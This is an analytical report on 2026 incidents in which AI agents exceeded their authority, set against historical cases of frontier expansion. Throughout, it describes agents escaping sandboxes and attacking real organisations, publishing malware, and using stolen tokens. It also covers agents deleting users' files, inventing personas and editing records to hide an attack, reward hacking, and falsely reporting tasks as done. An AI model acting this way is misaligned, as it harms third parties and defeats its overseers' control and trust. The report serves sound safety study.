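Disobedience best describes what most of the attackers did. They had clear instructions about which flaw to use, they broke through technical barriers, and many wrote that they were going beyond their task. Their disobedience need not imply a settled wish to defy OpenAI. A chain of thought may leave out much of what drives a model's behaviour, and these transcripts were often millions of words or word fragments long. An agent could have noted a limit and lost track of it many steps later.

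A few agents refused to take part. One saw others gaining control of Hugging Face's servers and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Such refusals suggest that these models could recognise the limit and keep to it, even with reduced safeguards. But METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent tried. Some of these agents thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it.

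## Claude models that attacked real systems during tests in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to look for similar behaviour in its own security tests. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude agents had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A further search of 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

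Each Claude agent worked alone and reached the internet through a connection that should have been closed, whereas OpenAI's agents had forced their way out of a closed environment and worked together in their hundreds.

Anthropic could restart an agent's run from a chosen point, with different evidence or instructions, to see whether it would still attack. Historians have no such way to test whether Cherniaev would still have attacked Tashkent if his orders had been clearer.

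### The tests and the instructions

The four incidents covered seven runs by four models. Irregular, an outside company, built all the tests. As in OpenAI's test, the agent had to retrieve a flag, this time from a fictional organisation's computers. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's products, and each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

| Model | Runs | What the agent did to real systems | How the run ended |
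|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took control of an outside party's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its budget |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Downloaded a company's user records and, in at least one run, deleted an account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
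| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's systems | The agent stopped |

According to their prompts, the agents were in a simulation without internet access. The statement about internet access was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. None of the prompts specified which systems the agent could attack. The agents had no orders about outside systems, unlike Cherniaev, who had contradictory orders about Tashkent.

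If an agent is told that it has no internet access and then gets online, it has learned that its operators were wrong about the test. It then has good reason to doubt that they meant it to attack whatever it finds there, even though what they told it was not an order to stay offline.

### Within reach, so assumed to be allowed

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions against the intended target, it came across a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. It wrote in its chain of thought that the website and its users were real, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and its machine could reach the site.

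The agent mistook network access to the company for authorisation to attack it, which nobody had given. The mistake is understandable up to a point, since designers of security tests often include realistic details, and an agent might expect them to have blocked anything off limits. But the designers could not have authorised an attack on a real company without the company's consent.

Anthropic later interrupted copies of the run to ask the agent what it thought it was attacking. On average, the agent gave a 47% chance that the company had an arrangement with the organisers and a 25% chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

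When researchers asked the agent whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the agent always conceded that its actions were not permitted. The follow-up was leading, and Anthropic found that wording affected the answers, so the agent may not have known this all along. But the concession suggests that it could have worked this out by asking itself who had given permission.

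The researchers then tested what would have stopped the attack. They used a method called resampling, in which they cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed something in it and had the model continue from there many times. For longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the responses of the outside systems. The table below shows the share of continuations in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company.

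| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Did something more serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was a real, long-established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the agent lacked authorisation made a large difference, while more proof that the company was real made almost none because the agent already accepted that. For this model, a sentence in the original prompt stating which systems were in scope might well have prevented the attack, although the experiment tested reminders close to the moment of decision, not instructions given 1,800 actions earlier.

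### Mythos 5 and the "simulated" internet

Mythos 5 decided to complete its task by publishing malicious software on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and waiting for the fictional company to install it. It spent most of the session trying to open the accounts it needed, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number.

Early on, the agent noticed that PyPI looked like part of the real internet and wrote that, if so, publishing the software there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It later convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. When outside security companies installed the software to inspect it, the agent treated them as actors in the exercise.

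Mythos 5 was capable of judging the evidence more accurately than it did during the run. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. The original agent had clearly recognised only 1% as real. Just after it committed to the plan, the agent acknowledged in almost 90% of its answers that it might affect real systems, but by the time it published the software, the figure was close to zero.

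Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions. It also says the model was reckless, meaning that it tended to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm.

Resampling showed that Mythos 5's stated view of whether its target was real had little effect on what it did. When the researchers strengthened the signs that PyPI was real, the share of continuations in which the model said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of continuations, much as before. It stopped publishing the software by the original route only when told outright that the system was live on the public internet, and it still looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of those continuations.

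Reminding the agent of its limits also worked, but the effect weakened within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last message before a harmful action told it to deal only with systems named in its task, but only 40% of the time when the same message came three turns earlier. Anthropic found the same pattern in Opus 4.7 and the internal research model, and suspects that the agent's own recent activity made it more likely to continue.

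### The agent that stopped

The internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, partway through the task. The model went looking for it and reached the internet. After a long series of checks, it concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet, and it took neighbouring machines to be other contestants' targets. It began breaking into them, and more than 450 actions later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

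In July Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign. The model was the newest of the three then under review, and the company wrote that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but that it would need more tests to be confident.

In later tests, the researchers restarted the run from the moment of recognition, and the agent stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. It could still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and an agent that carries on once may be more likely to carry on again.

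The model stopped every time the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and it never stopped when they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. Its conclusion about whether the target was real therefore seems to have affected its behaviour much more than Mythos 5's did, but it rarely reached the right conclusion without help.

Letting the agent end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible also made a large difference. In an experiment with instructions that allowed this, the agent gave up every time within four turns of losing its target.

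Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had rarely given up on impossible tasks, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up. It had accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and used a command that was supposed to end the run. The command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software, which left the agent with no working way to quit. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, but it also broke into an outside party's machine and never questioned whether it was authorised to do so.

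### Anthropic withdraws its first explanation

In its July account, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. It argued that the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones because the prompt had misinformed them.

This explanation relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. Anthropic withdrew it in September, writing that the company "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on the model's own statements. Anthropic now considered Mythos 5 the most worrying case.

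Governments had faced the same difficulty with officers like Napier, who reported on their own conduct. Anthropic could question copies of its agents and replay their decisions, but doing so did not establish what Mythos 5 believed. The researchers also examined the model's internal activity and, in 19% of the actions where it called its surroundings simulated, found a signal that it might also be representing them as real. They consider this weak evidence because the tool they used sometimes produces false explanations.

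In its new account, Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the operators had properly isolated the tests from the internet. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks. METR will have access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

Anthropic also looked for causes in its training and found no single one, but it regrets choosing the second of two versions of Mythos 5 that it had trained. The first version's training included tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and the model earned a reward on them only by accepting failure. The second version's training left these tasks out and penalised unnecessary questions to the user. Anthropic chose the second version because employees found it much more usable and tests at the time showed only a small decline in alignment.

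Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out those tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more such tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had a choice of candidates, unlike an empire filling a remote post, and it chose the model that asked fewer questions.

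### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Mythos 5 was also responsible for most of a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%.

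In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, software that anyone can propose changes to. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents.

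AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because such instructions had not previously seemed necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

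In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the attack in a simulation to see whether better information would have stopped it. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary, since a model can process only so much text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and made up to 16 edits to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

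They also asked copies of Mythos 5 directly about the attack. With about four of the 16 edits, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16, it still attacked in every continuation. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 continuations. An explicit prohibition again reduced attacks far more than facts about the target did.

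This appears to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one flat statement about the public internet was enough to stop the same model. One possible reason is where the information appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output from the system the agent was using, while AISI put its facts in a long summary, where they may have had less influence.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may work better when the model answers a direct question than when it is in the middle of a long, hard task. If so, asking an agent whether it understands its limits is a poor test of whether it will keep to them. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

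The researchers also found that Mythos 5's arguments were one-sided. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, which many human programmers also use. Every argument that the researchers classed as clearly invalid favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary confusion should have produced some errors in the other direction. They think the bias probably comes from a drive to complete the task, but they lack the information about Mythos 5's training that could confirm this.

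### How often other models do it

Both organisations built simulated tests to measure how common this behaviour is. Anthropic gave its models security exercises that they could solve only by going outside their stated limits, and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outside system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5, both newer models. Anthropic also tested whether models would try to leave their sandboxes during ordinary programming work. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 scenarios and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

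| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to leave the sandbox (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did worst of these four models on every measure, so its poor record is probably not an accident of one test. The rates themselves are much less reliable. Opus 5 scored 31% in one test and 1% in another, partly because Anthropic counted a wider range of actions in the first.

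Anthropic warns that the rates of bad behaviour it measured are probably too high, because the AI model running its test tries to provoke such behaviour. It also does not know how often agents meet impossible tasks or vague limits in real use. The models took severely harmful actions only when they thought, correctly in these tests, that the environment or at least the people in it were fake.

The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 21% and 22% of runs, although both had been involved in the real incidents. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so more often, despite improving on Mythos 5.

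Anthropic also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its released models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. This result fits OpenAI's finding that its research model had sometimes earned rewards in training for probing beyond its limits.

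The low rates for the newest models in AISI's test may not reflect better behaviour. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment. The newer Claude models suspected this much more often and may have held back for that reason. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether this or a real improvement explained the low rates. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra poses a different problem, because it tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs but had also stated in 89% of them that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

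## Unauthorised actions by AI agents in ordinary use

Most people use AI agents for ordinary tasks, such as writing code, researching on the web or tidying an inbox, and the agent works with their real files and accounts. Overreach here is usually less dramatic than breaking into a company. The agent works around an obstacle when it should have stopped, or deletes something nobody asked it to delete. In an early example from July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database.

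### Working around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes things that Claude models did on real websites without the company intending them to. Some belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool on a university's website that it needed for a scientific analysis. The model found a script on the university's server that would return any file it asked for, and used it to fetch the script's own code. The code contained an injection flaw, which lets an outsider slip commands into a program's input, and the model used the flaw to run commands on the server.

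During a statistics project for an Anthropic researcher, Mythos 5 took an access token, a kind of digital key, from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query the agency's database without paying the fee. In another case, it found working tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and sent requests directly to the server behind the map. Claude models also used link-shortening services to get around limits in their tool for fetching web pages.

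Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The researcher presumably wanted the statistics. But only the state agency could waive the fee, so the researcher could not have authorised the model to avoid it.

Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the incidents in its security tests. That seems right about the harm. But in September, Anthropic had said the misconduct in those tests was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The university case was a milder version of the same conduct, and it happened during a scientific analysis.

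The report doesn't establish how common such behaviour is. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed. The company began its search in July with security tests, then widened it to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It is still going through a much larger set of lower-risk transcripts, so it may well find more incidents.

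### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then perform them. One page, on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, had a form for tips.

The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

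ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's limits on the model, which barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data or submitting "anything destructive", but not from sending in forms. A person would probably have realised that they still shouldn't invent a witness statement in a murder case. A list of forbidden actions covers only those its writer thinks of beforehand, and nobody at Anthropic seems to have thought of this one.

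"Persistence" is a poor description of this case, because the model faced no restriction. Anthropic believes that the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. This is plausible, since the model had nothing obvious to gain, but its intent would have made no difference to a detective who acted on the tip.

The police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and said it had never reached homicide investigators. They were angrier about the timing, and called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police said Anthropic told them on 7 October.

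News of the capture of Tashkent had taken about a month to reach Saint Petersburg, but distance did not cause Anthropic's delay. Anthropic found most of the cases in its report by searching transcripts after the event, so it probably had a record of the tip all along and had not yet looked at it.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It says its new blocking software stopped every case in the report. This is an easy test, because Anthropic already knew what the software had to catch. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification.

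### GPT-5.6 Sol and the deleted files

OpenAI warned about unauthorised deletions before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that some of the Hugging Face attackers ran on. In its system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, "though absolute rates remain low".

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes deployment simulation, which provided part of the evidence. Researchers take real conversations between users and an older model and have the new model respond instead. This should give a better idea of everyday behaviour than test questions that experts have designed to be tricky. In these simulations, Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, a category that includes some deletions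 of data.

OpenAI attributed the model's unauthorised actions to its eagerness to finish the task and to reading instructions too permissively, treating any action as allowed unless the user had explicitly forbidden it. Anthropic's automated check for its coding agent instead treats an action as unauthorised unless the user has allowed it.

In one of the card's examples, a user told Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. (A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a shared server.) Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so without asking it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, which its permissions also covered. It shut down the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. When the user objected, Sol stopped and acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost.

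Public complaints followed in July 2026. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI start-up OthersideAI, wrote that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Bruno Lemos, a developer, reported losing his entire production database, the live data that an application depends on. According to the Chinese news report *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026), Lemos had asked only for a small set of test data. Sol produced it and ran some tests, then began a clean-up he had not requested. Lemos had made a backup by hand about an hour earlier.

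OpenAI confirmed that the deletions had happened. It called them rare and an honest mistake, according to Jucan (2026) in *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*, a Romanian news report. A few social media posts can't show how often such deletions happen, and users' own settings may have contributed to some of the losses.

Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI product head, wrote that Codex, the company's coding agent, sometimes deleted a user's home folder by mistake when the user had given it full access to their computer. He said the model had been trying to point HOME, the setting programs use to find that folder, at a temporary folder.

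This could account for what happened to Shumer's Mac. It doesn't obviously account for Lemos's database, or for the three virtual machines, where Sol had picked substitutes for the targets it was given. Some of the deletions were probably accidents in carrying out a permitted step, while in others the agent made a decision that belonged to the user. Better programming might prevent the accidents, but preventing the unauthorised decisions requires an agent that asks the user before acting.

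OpenAI also warned in the system card that the model could be deceptive when it reported results to users. Misleading reports make overreach harder to catch, even though they aren't overreach themselves. For example, a user deciding whether to accept an analysis needs to know if it depends on a file that the agent never found. Napier's superiors had the same problem when he did not forward the notes of Outram's meetings.

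In its own tests, OpenAI found that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. This improvement may not extend to other kinds of work, because the model often tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's security exercise.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Company reports mostly describe cases that somebody noticed afterwards. *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February 2026, describes an experiment in which Shapira, Wendler and colleagues watched agents as they worked. The team set up six agents using OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging services. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, with an email account, access to the chat service Discord and an unrestricted command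 line. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

The study describes eleven cases and counts at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information and damaged their own systems. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not.

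In one case, a researcher, Natalie, gave a made-up password to Ash, an agent belonging to another researcher, Chris, and asked it to keep the password secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, and after she kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email account. She approved, then approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash carried out the reset and lost access to its mail.

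Ash asked before taking a drastic step, which is what people usually want from an agent, but it asked Natalie, who had no authority over Chris's agent. The OpenAI agent that waited for a "GO" from another agent had made the same mistake.

The researchers did not try to estimate how often such failures occur, and their set-up made failures likely. They ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. But their agents rarely took the initiative and usually asked for detailed instructions, even when a researcher had told them to act on their own.

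### How common it is

Published rates of overreach differ widely because they count different things. Zhang and colleagues found unauthorised actions in 19% of completed runs. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the company's system card.

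An agent may produce hundreds of completions (single model outputs) in one task. If a task takes 200 completions and each has an independent 0.01% chance of including a workaround, about 2% of such tasks would include at least one. That is still well below Zhang and colleagues' 19%, but they deliberately made the unauthorised actions possible and used different models. Anthropic's figure also includes only what its monitoring detected.

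The way a test begins also affects the results. According to the same notes, Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18–25% of the time in coding tests where the researchers wrote the start of its output, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. These tests are useful for comparing the two models but are a poor guide to how often either behaves destructively in ordinary use.

The available evidence is consistent with agents rarely overreaching in any one step of ordinary work but doing so fairly often across all their work. At a rate of one in 10,000, a million completions would include 100 workarounds. Most would probably do little harm, as with the cases in Anthropic's October report. The losses that Shumer and Lemos described were serious because the agent could reach important data and delete it before anyone intervened.

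### Prompts, standing approvals and least privilege

Before the agent runs a command or edits a file, a permission prompt shows the user the proposed action, which the user can approve or reject. Many users tire of these prompts. They can often grant a standing approval, which lets the agent repeat a type of action without asking again, or switch to a mode with full access and no prompts.

A standing approval saves time because the user decides only once, but they do so before knowing the details. Someone who permanently allows an agent to delete temporary files is trusting it to recognise which files are temporary. It can get this wrong, and the mix-up over HOME was roughly that sort of mistake.

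Claude Code users accept 93% of requests, which suggests but doesn't prove that many of them have stopped reading the prompts. If 93% of requests are harmless, a careful user would accept that many. Measuring carelessness would require mixing clearly unauthorised requests with ordinary ones and counting how many of the unauthorised ones users approved. Evaluating an automatic check likewise requires measuring both the share of unauthorised actions it lets through and the share of legitimate actions it blocks, because a check that blocked everything would let through no unauthorised actions but would be useless.

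Prompts also work better for some actions than for others. A user who had asked Sol to delete machines 1, 2 and 3 could easily have spotted a request to delete machine 5. The commands Mythos Preview sent to the university's server would have been much harder to judge, since they might have looked like ordinary web requests to anyone but a security specialist. Haiku 4.5 wrote to the Philadelphia police during an automated test, when there was probably nobody to ask.

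Narrow permissions, which security engineers call least privilege, rely less on the user's attention and limit the damage a mistake can do. An agent producing test data, for instance, does not need the password to the live database.

Anthropic similarly advises people who use Claude in their web browser to set up a separate browser profile that has no access to their banking, health care or government accounts. The password manager 1Password can also fill in a login for Claude, so the model can use the account without receiving the password. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has cut the number of its own human and automated accounts with standing access to customer data or to the files that make up its models. Its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default.

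In *Claude “Hacked” My Website (But It Didn’t Go Rogue)*, Furze describes giving Claude Code what he thought was a simple job. Claude Code went to extreme lengths to finish it, taking advantage of some of his lapses in common sense and overstepping clear boundaries. He says it was mostly his own fault.

Even careful users control only the access they grant. Mythos 5 found the tokens for the property map in a settings file on somebody else's website, so narrower credentials from Anthropic would not have stopped it. Limiting which sites it could contact might have, but an agent doing open-ended web research needs to visit sites that nobody has listed in advance.

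## How departures from authority grow over time

An agent can take a series of steps that each look minor and end up doing something its principal would have refused at the start. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find out why the weekly sales report has stopped arriving. The agent reads the error log, learns that a data file is damaged, and finds a backup in a colleague's folder. It opens the folder with a password that the colleague left in a settings file. The disk is too full to restore the backup, so the agent deletes some of the colleague's older files. The user would have said no if the agent had asked at the start whether it could use a colleague's password and delete her files to investigate a missing report.

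The user had asked only for the cause, so the agent's authority ended once it had read the log. Each later action went slightly further than the one before, and the agent never compared any of them with the original request. Russia's advance followed a similar pattern. In February 1863 ministers postponed even joining the two lines of forts. A proposal to annex Tashkent would very probably have failed at that meeting, but the city was Russian three and a half years later.

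Four processes can produce such a sequence. A gain may create a new border to defend, everyday practice may drift from the rules, success may earn a reward, or an old instruction may lose its influence.

### New borders to defend

Businessmen who thought the empire an expensive anachronism increasingly controlled British policy in the first three quarters of the nineteenth century, yet the empire kept growing. Galbraith tried to explain why in *The “Turbulent Frontier” as a Factor in British Expansion* (1960, online 2009). A governor who faced disorder just beyond his border would annex the district to end it. This gave him a new border and new neighbours, and the disorder started again further out.

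Gorchakov made much the same argument in a memorandum to Russia's European embassies in November 1864, two months after Cherniaev took Chimkent. He wrote that a state in Russia's position could either leave its frontier in permanent disorder or push further into difficult country, where each step required greater sacrifices. He compared Russia with the United States, the Dutch in their colonies, France in Algeria and Britain in India. *Inadvertent Expansion* quotes him as writing that in all these cases "the greatest difficulty is to know when to stop".

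The same facts could support stopping. In a joint paper that autumn, Gorchakov and Miliutin argued that every conquest lengthened the frontier, required more troops and money, and weakened Russia. Cherniaev instead kept advancing, first towards Chimkent to protect Aulie-Ata, which he had held for about a month, and then towards Tashkent to keep the emir of Bukhara out of the city.

Cherniaev met Kokandian troops outside Chimkent, so the danger was real. But he had been calling for expansion in the region since the late 1850s, before he had any of these towns to protect, and Anderson accuses him of inflating threats. In August 1864, for example, he asked the general staff whether Russia should wait until Europeans had taught Kokand to fight as well as the Russians did. The new borders seem to have given him better arguments for the expansion he already wanted.

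OpenAI's agents also used each gain to make the next. The notes they left each other on the package server helped them reach the internet in May 2026. In late June they became administrators of that server through a flaw in how it renewed logins. On 10 July, according to OpenAI, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for others. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make a Hugging Face server reveal its own credentials.

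Holding Chimkent had likewise put Tashkent within reach. But Galbraith's process requires a gain to bring new threats or duties, and the agents acquired few of these. They created a permanent user account on the package server to keep their access, and later had to stop their experiments from interfering with each other, but their purpose throughout the July attack was still to pass the test. Galbraith's turbulent frontier therefore fits them only loosely.

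It might better fit an agent with an ongoing job. If a company told an agent to keep its systems secure, each new system the agent took over would be another one to protect. None of the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI involved an agent with that kind of job.

### Practice that moves away from the rules

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The United States and its allies were enforcing a no-fly zone there to protect the Kurds. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an army officer and organisational scholar, blamed the accident largely on what he called practical drift, in which everyday practice slowly moves away from written procedure.

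The rules required fighters to sweep the zone before any other aircraft entered, but helicopter crews had routinely been flying in before the sweep without trouble. They also stayed on the radio frequency used outside the zone, and their transponders, which identify friendly aircraft, were sending the code used outside it. The fighter pilots expected no friendly aircraft in the zone, got no reliable signal that the Black Hawks were friendly, and mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. Controllers on an American radar plane had been in contact with the helicopters but did not intervene.

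In Snook's account, each departure from procedure made sense to the people involved. Waiting for the fighters would have delayed the helicopters' work, and nothing bad had happened when they did not wait. The danger came when two groups with their own habits met, each assuming that the other was following the written rules. Nobody intended the outcome, whereas Cherniaev and Ishiwara intended their conquests. Small routine departures may also have preceded some frontier conquests, but Anderson's dataset of completed expansions can't show this.

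People who join a unit often learn its habits from those already there. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can also pick up habits from earlier work. In its stock-trading simulation, the agent was told to maximise profit, while messages from outsiders urged it to care about the environment. Newer models working alone hardly strayed from their instructions in 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had strayed, and continue for ten more steps.

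Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued to depart from their instructions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to following them, but only GPT-5.1 did so consistently across all the tests. In a second simulation, where the agent decided the order in which an emergency department saw its patients, most models recovered. How readily an agent inherits drift therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

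The agent was in a similar position to a newcomer in a unit. It had the written rule and a record of how its predecessor had worked, and some models followed the record. But the simulation left out the meeting of two groups with incompatible habits, which Snook thought decisive. An operator can also start again with an agent that has never seen the record, which a commander can't easily do with a squadron.

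OpenAI's training runs come closer to Snook's pattern. Agents first left notes in shared systems to remind themselves of something or to test something. Other agents found the notes, inferred that other agents were present, and began using the same places to exchange information. As over Iraq, actual practice had drifted from written procedure without the leaders responsible for security incidents noticing.

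### Rewards for successful overreach

Cherniaev received a promotion after taking Aulie-Ata under orders and a decoration after taking Chimkent on his own initiative. He could reasonably have concluded that the tsar cared more about results than about orders.

It is harder to show that the rewards changed what he did. He had wanted to expand before he received any of them, and he still felt bound by his orders for a time after receiving the medal for Chimkent. In January 1865 he complained to a friend on the general staff that he would already have driven the Kokandians out of Tashkent but for his instructions. He waited about three more months before marching.

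Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI agents, acts on behaviour more directly. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader, often another program, scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that behaviour from high-scoring attempts becomes slightly more likely and behaviour from low-scoring ones slightly less likely. This repeats over a very large number of tasks.

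Suppose a task has no legitimate solution. In 98 of 100 attempts, the model stays within its limits and scores 0. In the other two, it breaks into an off-limits system, finds the answer and scores 1. In a common form of the method, the strength of each adjustment depends on the difference between the attempt's score and the group's average, here 0.02. Each break-in counts for +0.98 and each honest attempt for −0.02. The next 100 attempts will probably include more break-ins, although nobody set out to encourage them.

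OpenAI found real cases of this when it reviewed the training of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to write files into the environment that held the original, copied the code and earned a reward. Another had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular "updated" time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time, which also earned it a reward.

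According to OpenAI's review of the model's chains of thought, such out-of-bounds probing became more frequent over part of a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common overall, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data without permission, rose sharply.

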